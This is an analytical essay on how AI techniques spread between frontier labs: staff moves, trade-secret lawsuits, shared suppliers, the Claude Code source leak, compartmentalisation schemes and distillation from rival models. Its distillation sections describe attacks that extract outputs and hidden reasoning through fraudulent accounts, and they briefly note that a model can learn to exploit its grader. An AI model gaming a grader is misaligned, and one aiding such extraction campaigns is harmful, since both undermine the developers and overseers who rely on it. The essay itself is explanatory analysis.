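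A productive company might attract better recruits, which would create the same pattern without any transfer of knowledge. To address this, Wang and colleagues also used differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements, which bar people from joining a competitor, and the result held. They assume that enforcement affects productivity only by changing who can move.

Companies gained significantly from hiring from firms with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experiments, but little from hiring elsewhere. Frontier labs run experiments constantly, so their former employees may be especially useful to a rival. But most of the 16,000 companies don't build frontier models. Someone who moves from one retailer to another and improves its product recommendations may have brought valuable experience but no private technique.

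In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied company value, an outcome even further removed from technique. They used a database of about 535 million employment records to reconstruct moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They scored each company with PageRank, a formula that gives more weight to workers who arrive from companies with high scores. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of this score was associated with a 2.3% higher company value the following year, after adjusting for workforce size and other factors.

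That association could reflect know-how that new workers brought, but the same qualities that attract talent to these companies may also attract investors. The data end in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, before the present competition for researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic were also private companies then, so they had no stock-market value to compare.

The study also measured how often companies stayed in the core of the network (the top tenth by PageRank), which bears on how long an advantage in talent lasts. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of companies in the core for AI workers were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% in the core for other workers. The leading companies in AI hiring therefore changed more often, although a company that drops out of the core does not lose everything its staff know.

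The clearest evidence would be a method that appeared at a lab soon after someone who knew it joined, but there seems to be no well-documented public case between frontier labs. The closest case is from the self-driving car industry, where WeRide's former chief executive and its former head of hardware technology allegedly copied its source code and founded a rival, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left WeRide, AllRide demonstrated driving abilities that WeRide's expert thought impossible to develop independently in that time. AllRide also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors placed it elsewhere. According to Beck Reed Riden, the expert testified that this position was consistent with using WeRide's code, and in 2019 the court found the evidence strong enough for a preliminary injunction.

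The WeRide case shows how a transfer of know-how can be detected, but it involved allegedly copied files, so it is little help in judging what an engineer can recreate from memory. A sudden improvement after a hire would also be much weaker evidence of a transfer at a frontier lab, because these labs release new abilities so often and work on such similar problems.

### What an employer can forbid

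California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, generally does not enforce non-compete agreements. Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) quotes Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, as saying that a rival may lawfully hire hundreds of a company's employees, but that there is a problem if they take confidential documents and the rival uses them.

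California's courts reject the argument that a company's former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar job, because accepting it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a ban on changing jobs. Many other American jurisdictions allow this argument. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), a California court also held that possessing a secret without using it is not misappropriation.

DeepMind is headquartered in London, and English courts can enforce a non-compete if its terms are reasonable. According to reports Nolan cited in 2025, DeepMind was holding some researchers to non-competes of six to twelve months. They meanwhile received their normal salaries but had no active work.

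After a year away from the lab, a researcher's technical knowledge is less current. By Ho's estimates, the methods she knew when she left would need roughly three to ten times as much computation to match the newest ones. Her judgement about experiments fades less, and her knowledge of what failed may still save a rival months of work. DeepMind's embargo on some of its papers similarly delays outsiders, but a researcher who finishes a non-compete may know things the lab never plans to publish.

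A merged company would not face these limits, because it would own all its partners' files. Its engineers could lawfully share source code, experiment logs and full data recipes that they could not take to a new job. Hiring already spreads short ideas and general judgement between labs, so a merger would add most where the know-how is too large to remember or too well protected to take.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

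Companies increasingly use trade-secret suits to protect AI technology, because competition for engineers is fierce and other intellectual property law offers little protection, according to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed one of the best-known suits after eight of its engineers and executives allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025.

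xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, in August 2025 and OpenAI itself a month later. It alleged that Li had uploaded the entire source code of its Grok models to a personal cloud account before he left the company. It also accused another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code to his own device before joining OpenAI. The secrets that xAI listed included training and fine-tuning processes, ways of splitting text into tokens, the design of its computing clusters and even data-centre cabling. Li has denied wrongdoing. OpenAI said that Fraiture had deleted the material before he started work there.

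Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it. She found that xAI had described what its employees did before joining OpenAI, but had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI acquired or used the secrets or encouraged anyone to take them. Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* reported her earlier warning, in tentative comments on one worker, that xAI's reasoning came "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession". xAI asked for six months to investigate, but Lin refused because the company should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

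xAI's revised complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training, which Li understood, and wanted the secrets behind Grok 4, a model that xAI had released in July 2025. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case again, this time with prejudice, so xAI cannot revise its claims and try again in her court.

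*Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports Judge Lin's reasoning. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Employers routinely ask candidates about earlier work, and Lin did not want to make them liable whenever they asked. She concluded that letting xAI continue would be futile.

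xAI's earlier success against Li had weakened its case against OpenAI. A court had barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Because Li never started work there, Judge Lin had no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used anything he took.

The dismissal leaves open whether know-how spread. Lin decided that xAI's factual claims, even if true, would not make OpenAI liable, and the case ended before a trial could test what had reached OpenAI's systems. Trade-secret law covers only part of what spreads. If former xAI employees told their new colleagues in general terms that an approach had proved disappointing, OpenAI could have benefited without breaking the law, but the ruling gives no evidence that this happened.

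A full investigation might not have settled the matter either. As Tishler points out, the code behind a frontier model runs to millions of lines, and even its developers cannot fully explain how the finished model works. A plaintiff might find a copied file on a rival's computer and still be unable to show that the file improved the rival's model.

Job interviews can also spread know-how, even if the candidate never joins the lab. A candidate describing a past project may reveal that an approach works, even without explaining how to implement it.

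### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple has had more success in its suit against OpenAI, though the case concerns hardware and not AI training. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware chief Tang Tan and the former iPhone engineer Chang Liu, accusing them of conspiring to obtain confidential information about product design, manufacturing, components, testing and suppliers. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to extract confidential information from job candidates, while OpenAI argues that Apple is treating ordinary interviews as theft.

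At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was more doubtful about Apple's request to inspect every device and repository that held its secrets. He was still considering OpenAI's request to dismiss the case. OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*.

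OpenAI has also accused Apple of benefiting when an employee returned to Apple from OpenAI. It says the employee sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts, then presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple says it has found no evidence for the claim.

Later in October, a judge ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026) reports that the trial will not begin until July 2027. If those records become public, they could show how a frontier lab questions recruits from a competitor. xAI's case never got far enough to examine this.

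## Conversation, shared suppliers and accidental leaks

Know-how can also reach a rival without anyone changing jobs. Researchers from different labs meet at conferences and parties, their employers buy services from the same companies, and labs sometimes publish files by mistake.

Whether know-how can spread by conversation depends largely on how long it takes to convey. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or about 4,500 words in a half-hour call. That is plenty to explain DeepSeek's GRPO and why it saves memory. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines, at ten words a line, would take about 55 hours to read aloud. In half an hour, an engineer could describe the pipeline's main parts and the worst problems her team had met, but the listener's lab would still have to build its own.

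Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sorted their experts' comments with a scheme that describes algorithmic insights as ideas someone could share in a 30-minute call. The same entry mentions that knowing what does not work is important. A failure can be even quicker to pass on than a method, since saying "we tried that at full scale and it didn't help" takes a few seconds.

### What RAND's experts worried about

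In May 2025 RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco on how AI labs might lose their techniques. Ten experts attended, ten more contributed remotely, and RAND also interviewed eight experts. The participants gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which means getting information from people instead of computers. They worried about spies and bribes, and about employees who accidentally reveal sensitive details in casual conversation, conference talks or social settings.

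Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several reasons why AI researchers may be prone to accidental leaks. Their profession values open discussion, and they may not realise which technical details their employer considers secret. They are also less guarded at dinners and receptions.

Each expert at the workshop rated whether a threat was feasible on a two-point scale, and RAND converted the combined ratings into scores from 1 to 5. A high score therefore means the experts agreed that a leak was possible. The workshop did not measure any leaks, so the scores don't show how often they occur. Only one of the 20 participants was listed as an expert in AI research, while most specialised in some branch of security. They may know much less about what friends at rival labs tell each other than about how spies draw out secrets. RAND's entry on drawing out secrets in conversation cites no case from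 an AI lab.

### Why engineers help their competitors

The best-known study of such conversations is Eric von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), which covers American steel minimills, where scrap is melted in electric furnaces. Von Hippel, a scholar of innovation at MIT, interviewed managers at eleven firms. Ten routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help it set up unfamiliar equipment.

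Typically, an engineer with a problem would call someone he had met at a conference who now worked on similar equipment elsewhere. She would tell him the answer if it was helpful but not vital to her own firm and he seemed to know enough to return the favour later. A manager at Bayou Steel said, "How much is exchanged depends on what the other guy knows". Nobody kept accounts, but engineers felt strongly obliged to reciprocate.

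Von Hippel explains this with a simple model in which two firms each have one technique the other lacks. A technique is worth R to a firm if its rival has it too, and R + ΔR if the rival does not. The table shows what one firm gains in each case, with invented values for R and ΔR.

| Outcome for the firm | Value | R = 10, ΔR = 4 | R = 10, ΔR = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms share | 2R | 20 | 20 |
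| Neither firm shares | R + ΔR | 14 | 25 |
| It learns without sharing | 2R + ΔR | 24 | 35 |
| It shares without learning | R | 10 | 10 |

Sharing benefits both firms if R is greater than ΔR. If ΔR is 4, each firm gets 20 if both share and 14 if neither does. A firm could get 24 by taking its rival's technique and sharing nothing in return, but the rival's engineers might then stop helping it. If ΔR is 15, both firms do better when neither shares.

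The value of exclusive knowledge can change quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they freely exchanged most know-how with rivals, stopped as a competition for an important government contract approached, and started again afterward. The rivals could have worked out the same things for themselves, but not before the deadline. This fits the model, though von Hippel could test it only against anecdotes.

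Engineers can also misjudge what a technique is worth. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton because no other minimill could roll a certain shape of steel. By comparison, ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make in 1981. The firm kept the method private for several years, until its production staff apparently explained it to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

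Von Hippel found that this kind of know-how trading was rare or absent among companies that make parts from powdered metal. The one steel firm in his sample that did not trade, Quanex, said secrecy was normal among makers of specialty steels.

### What AI researchers tell each other

Some of what AI engineers know meets von Hippel's conditions for sharing. If an engineer finds a fault in a public software library, for example, her lab loses little by telling a rival, because the rival could find the fault itself in a few days. A method that doubles compute efficiency is worth far more if rivals don't have it. Frontier labs also release models so often that a delay of a month or two may always matter to them, as it does to an aerospace firm before a contract. The model therefore predicts that their researchers will share small fixes and keep quiet about major advances.

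First-hand evidence about this is scarce. Buck, who studies AI safety outside the labs, says in his post with Anders that the lab researchers he knows through that field usually tell him only what their employers would approve of. Other researchers have occasionally volunteered what seemed to be important proprietary information. He also says some labs are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that friends at one company often give him "great gossip" about another.

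The leaks to Buck are hard to explain as trades, because he has no competing model and may have had nothing to offer in return. What he heard could still reach a rival. Some minimill managers avoided telling direct competitors anything but knew that they couldn't control what other firms passed on.

But conversation doesn't seem to have made most techniques common knowledge among the labs. As far as Buck knows, relatively little information was widely known across frontier companies without also being public. If researchers regularly told their counterparts at other labs about new methods, there should be a lot of such shared but unpublished information.

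Reasoning models may be an example of a very valuable idea that stayed private for a time, even though a researcher could have explained it in a sentence. OpenAI was secretive at first about the reinforcement learning behind them, and Buck has heard that the company wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about it. If true, this suggests that a lab can be badly wrong about what its competitors know, so asking each lab to list its secrets would be an unreliable way to estimate what a merger would add.

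Buck guesses that a job at a frontier lab would be as useful to him as seeing all public information and rumours 2.5 months early. Lab employees he asked gave a similar median figure. His estimate is about information useful for AI safety, and he considers algorithms the least important part of what insiders know. A competitor trying to copy a training method might value inside access much more.

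### Suppliers that several labs use

Suppliers also spread know-how between the minimills. They visited many plants to sell, repair or advise on equipment, and quickly told others in the industry about any modifications they noticed.

AI labs also share suppliers. A data-labelling company sees which questions a lab wants human experts to answer and how it wants the answers graded. A company that builds training environments, in which models practise tasks such as using office software, learns which skills its customers are trying to improve. Cloud companies may store a lab's research code and data, and chip companies may learn about an unreleased model while helping a lab run it efficiently. Contracts can stop these suppliers from giving one customer's files to another, but their staff still learn from each project. A labelling company that helped one lab develop a good grading guide would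 probably write a better one for the next lab.

One such supplier, Scale AI, provided training data to Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its customers often shared proprietary data and prototype products with it, according to a Reuters report reprinted by Ada Derana. In June 2025, Meta was investing $14.3 billion in Scale and had hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). Five people told Reuters that Meta's competitors feared Scale might reveal their research priorities and plans.

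Google had spent about $150 million on Scale's services in 2024, roughly a sixth of Scale's revenue, and now planned to cut ties. Microsoft and xAI were also backing away. OpenAI phased out its work with Scale too, but it had begun to pull back months before the deal. The labs' reactions are good evidence that they thought a supplier could reveal something useful to a rival. There is no public evidence that Meta learned a competitor's technique through Scale.

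A security breach at another supplier, Mercor, raised similar concerns in 2026. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to help train AI models. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that the company said it was one of thousands of firms affected by the compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting software to AI models. The hacking group Lapsus$ said it had Mercor's data and posted samples, which referred to Slack messages and what appeared to be support tickets. According to TechInformed, Mercor would not say whether the incident was connected to the group's claims, or whether anyone had accessed or misused customer or contractor data.

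Bindley (2026) reported in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* that Meta had paused its work with Mercor and begun an investigation. By then Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits. The exposed material allegedly included contractors' recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims in the lawsuits.

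The breach is confirmed, but no one has publicly confirmed that it revealed any lab's training methods. Screenshots of contractors at work could show what a lab was asking them to do, which might reveal its priorities but not how it used the results. Labs seem to find such suppliers too useful to give up. In July, Dina (2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, although according to the article's headline, Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach.

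### The Claude Code exposure

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its tool for writing software with AI. Companies usually compress such programs into a form that is hard to read, but version 2.1.88 included a file that let anyone recover the original code. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file. Within hours, people had copied the code to several public sites, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Anthropic removed the package, but DeepLearning.AI's article *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had already made more than 40,000 copies.

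Anthropic confirmed that the release contained "some internal source code". In a statement to Nolan (2026) for *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, the company called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved.

The leak contained about 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. The code was the harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions for using other tools and limits its behaviour. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the files revealed the agent's design, its connections to other tools and its logic for carrying out tasks. Readers also found signs of unreleased features and further evidence of a forthcoming model.

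Harnesses count as algorithmic know-how under RAND's definition, and Nolan notes that at least some of Claude Code's abilities come from its harness. A competitor could study the code to see how Anthropic had solved particular problems, then use the ideas to improve its own product. It could not learn this from a conversation, because the code was ten times as long as the pipeline that would take 55 hours to read aloud.

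The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model. The files were for a program that customers install to send requests to a model on Anthropic's servers, so a rival would have learned little from them about how Anthropic trains its models. The files also become less useful as Anthropic changes the product. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025, so competitors may already have known some of the design.

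### Security levels and compartments

Labs can try to limit leaks by restricting who knows what. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for algorithmic insights, each intended to stop a more capable adversary than the one before. Compartments are central to the scheme. Each holds information that only a named group may see, such as the details of one training method.

| Level | Intended to stop | Compartments | Burden on researchers |
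|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No special arrangements | Minimal |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Teams informally share sensitive work only with people who need it | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people | Noticeable limits on devices and sharing |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Encryption separates the compartments | Remote work only from approved places, strict travel rules |
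| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works in more than one top compartment | No remote work on protected insights, possibly living on site |

RAND thinks many frontier developers may already meet the first two levels, and Buck says AI companies compartmentalize some information. Even so, he estimates that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't. A lab that worries mainly about commercial rivals would benefit most from the second and third levels, which include training in what not to discuss and formal limits on who knows each method. The top two levels are designed for hostile states and would be very expensive for a lab that only wants to prevent gossip.

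Compartments could make leaks through conversation much less likely. Suppose each person who knows a method has a 0.5% chance of revealing it to a rival in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reveals it that year is 92% if 500 people know the method, but 12% if only 25 do.

Many of the most valuable ideas are hard to confine to 25 people. Too many people need the Chinchilla rule for their work, for example. AI tools can also weaken compartments, because a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal one team's method to another. Compartments can't stop a rival from finding the same technique independently. They would not have prevented the Claude Code exposure either, though a check of the package before release could have caught it.

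Dividing work into compartments could hinder research considerably. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ban on working in more than one top compartment especially difficult for AI labs, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A team that doesn't know about another team's failed experiment may also repeat it.

Even a modest slowdown can outweigh the benefit of secrecy. If separating its teams into compartments slowed a lab's research by 10%, the lab would lose 1.2 months of progress after one year and 2.4 months after two. Keeping each technique private for one extra month would not make up for this if rivals continued at their usual pace. Secrecy would help more if those rivals depended heavily on copying the lab.

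RAND measured neither the slowdown nor how much longer a technique would stay private. Its experts largely agreed that the strictest measures are costly but disagreed about whether the protection is worth it. For most methods, the third level looks like the most a lab could justify on commercial grounds alone.

Compartments would also limit what a merged company gained from its partners' secrets, because most of its researchers would learn little new if it kept the old restrictions on sharing between teams. Lifting those restrictions would let many more people learn each method, giving the remaining rivals more chances to hear about it.

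## Training on a rival's outputs

A lab can also learn from a rival without contact with the rival's staff or suppliers. It can query the rival's model as a customer would and train its own model on the answers. In this kind of distillation, the rival's model is the teacher and the lab's own model is the student.

Labs routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Gemini Flash, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, adds that academics commonly train on the outputs of commercial models and that most people in the field accept this. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic object when someone uses their models to build a competing one, and their terms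 of service forbid it.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. In the classic form of distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech recognition, the student learns from all of these probabilities. At each position in the text, training reduces the loss

L = −Σᵥ p(v) log q(v),

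where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. The original method also evens out the probabilities before comparing them, so that the student learns more from the options the teacher thinks unlikely.

Outsiders can rarely use this method with a closed model, because the company sells them text and not the full probabilities behind it. They can instead collect the teacher's answers and fine-tune the student to predict each token:

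L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer. Labs use the same loss to train on text written by people, so the student's lab needs no special software. Epoch AI points out that calling this "distillation" stretches the original meaning. Toner describes it as a way of creating synthetic training data.

Suppose both models must continue the phrase "Take the tablets with". The table shows how one training step would change the student's score for each word, before multiplying by the learning rate. (The model converts these scores into probabilities.)

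| | food | water | milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Student's probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Change using all the teacher's probabilities | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Change if the teacher writes "food" | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Change if the teacher writes "water" | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Change if the teacher writes "milk" | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

Each change is the target probability minus the student's current one. When the student is trained only on text, the target is 1 for the word the teacher wrote and 0 for the others. The teacher writes "food" 70% of the time, "water" 20% and "milk" 10%, and the average of the last three rows, weighted by those frequencies, equals the row above them. Sampled text therefore produces the same change on average, but less reliably. One time in five, the sampled word is "water", and training raises the student's probability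 for it even though that probability is already too high. An outsider needs more text to cancel out such errors.

### Using a rival's model as a grader

A lab can also have a rival's model score its student model's answers against a list of criteria, then use the scores as rewards for reinforcement learning. GRPO can use these scores just as it uses marks for right and wrong answers. Because the student model trains on its own attempts, it may find good answers that the rival's model would not have written.

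A grader is most useful when no simple rule can check the answer, as with an essay. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek made one using its own model, DeepSeek-V3. The company had V3 compare pairs of answers, judging each pair four times, and kept only the pairs with a clear difference. It then trained a separate reward model on 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because with more steps the model could learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. A rival's stronger model might be harder to exploit. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way.

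Labs also need large numbers of tasks for reinforcement learning, and a rival's model can write them. Anthropic says this was one purpose of the campaigns it detected.

### What the outputs leave out

Distillation copies a model's behaviour and only indirectly reveals the method that produced it. DeepSeek created about 800,000 examples to train smaller models to reason like R1. The examples contain worked solutions, but not GRPO's formula, the learning rate or the number of answers R1 attempted per question. A model trained on them can learn to check its work halfway through a problem, even if nobody at the lab training it knows how DeepSeek got R1 to do so.

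Outputs give some hints about method. A long solution that includes a first attempt, the discovery of a mistake and a new start shows a rival what successful reasoning looks like. This gives a lab a clearer target for training its own reasoning model, but the lab still has to work out how to reach it.

A lab that can collect a million good solutions from a rival often doesn't need to know how to train a model that writes them unaided. But it will need more outputs when the rival improves, and it can't use them to get far ahead of the rival. An explanation of the training method would be useful for longer, since a competitor could apply it to later models without collecting more outputs. Toner recounts that in 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and extracted information about how the company develops its technology.

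The student's lab still needs a lot of know-how. Toner stresses that distillation can only be part of the training process and that a lab cannot use it to steal a whole model. The lab must first pretrain a capable model or download one. It then has to choose which questions to ask the rival's model, discard bad answers and decide how to combine the rest with its other data.

DeepSeek did some of this work when it prepared the 800,000 examples. For about 600,000 reasoning examples, the company collected several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. Mathematics and programming made up three quarters of the total. Two labs with equal access to R1 could train quite different student models from it if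 one chose worse questions or couldn't tell which answers were right.

### How much of R1 the Qwen models learned

DeepSeek used the examples to fine-tune several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 test mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The number in each student's name is its size in billions of parameters.

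| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (not distilled from R1) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

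The largest Qwen model trained on R1's outputs came fairly close to R1. The smallest scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but did much worse in science and programming. Fine-tuning can evidently make a small model very good at mathematics without making it strong in general.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. Over the four tests, the distilled model averaged 71.55% and the reinforcement-learning model 58.45%. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) also reports a comparison by the French lab Mistral, in which the distilled model's lead was much smaller, 60.71 to 58.91. The advantage of distillation seems to depend heavily on the models and on how well the lab does reinforcement learning.

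In both comparisons, the lab owned the teacher model and could use as much of its reasoning as it wanted. A rival that saw only the model's final answers would probably learn less.

### Several-fold savings in compute

Epoch AI used the Qwen results to estimate how much compute distillation saves. Without distillation, a lab would need several times as much pretraining compute to match the students' scores on GPQA Diamond, and hundreds of times as much or more to match their scores on MATH. These estimates differ so much that Epoch AI suspects estimates from single tests are misleading.

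After looking at broader evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can make a lab several times more efficient, but probably not ten times. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training recipe, so distillation explains at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Using fewer tokens or parameters doesn't necessarily reduce compute by the same factor.

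Epoch AI also states that the Qwen students learned from R1's token probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) agrees with DeepSeek's paper, citing the model cards. The results are therefore more relevant to outsiders than Epoch AI assumed, at least where the teacher's reasoning is visible.

For example, if a lab has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation makes it three times as efficient, its effective compute rises to 30% of the leader's. The leader still has more than three times as much.

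The saving could be smaller in practice. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Labs may also tune distilled models to do well on popular tests, which would make them look better than they are. A leading lab could also keep its best models to itself or sell them only to selected customers.

Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives another reason for doubt. Epoch AI reports his argument that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many different settings, because it has to learn from its own trial and error. A teacher's answers mostly show what to do after the teacher's earlier steps, so a student that breaks a program halfway through a long task may reach a state that none of the examples cover. Reinforcement learning lets it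 practise recovering from its own mistakes.

If Lambert is right, a follower still has to build training environments, reliable checks on the answers and software that can run thousands of attempts at once, and it can't learn how from a rival's answers. DeepSeek reached a similar conclusion from its own experiments. It found distillation economical and effective for small models, but thought further advances might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

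### What Anthropic detected

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities the lab sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, programming, data analysis, vision |
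| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming agents, using tools |

Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence from technical records. Its post describes the kinds of evidence it used but doesn't reproduce the records. Anthropic competes with these labs and used the same post to argue for export controls on chips, so it had an interest in presenting the campaigns as important. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation to a committee of the US House of Representatives, saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

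The campaigns differed greatly in size. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Lambert thinks the amount of data MiniMax may have collected could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to train its Qwen students, but the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek is less than a fifth of the number of examples used to train those students. Those exchanges could still be valuable if DeepSeek used Claude mainly to grade answers. And Anthropic could count only the traffic it noticed on its own service.

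When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower can therefore start copying a new ability almost at once, long before it learns how the leader produced that ability, although it then has to train a model on the outputs it collects.

### Hiding the reasoning

A closed lab can make distillation less useful by hiding its model's reasoning. DeepSeek's mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens because they included R1's reasoning as well as its final solutions. A student model trained only on the solutions would have far less to imitate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes protected reasoning as the model's internal record of working through a task. Outsiders who extract it can learn things the final answer leaves out and may find it easier to reproduce the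 model's abilities.

The post, from 30 September 2026, reports a campaign to extract this reasoning. OpenAI first noticed the activity at the beginning of July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation.

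OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but was unsure whether all of it was related. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. Johnson had asked Moonshot for comment. OpenAI did not say whether anyone had trained a model on the reasoning.

Hiding a model's reasoning protects a lab only partly. It does little to stop a rival from using the model as a grader, since the rival needs only the score. It also can't stop a follower from training its own model on the reasoning of an open-weight model such as R1, which anyone can read. Labs can also block suspicious accounts, but Toner warns that many such measures would probably catch legitimate customers too.

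### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI development?

The broadest accusation came in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation. The three US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI model development.

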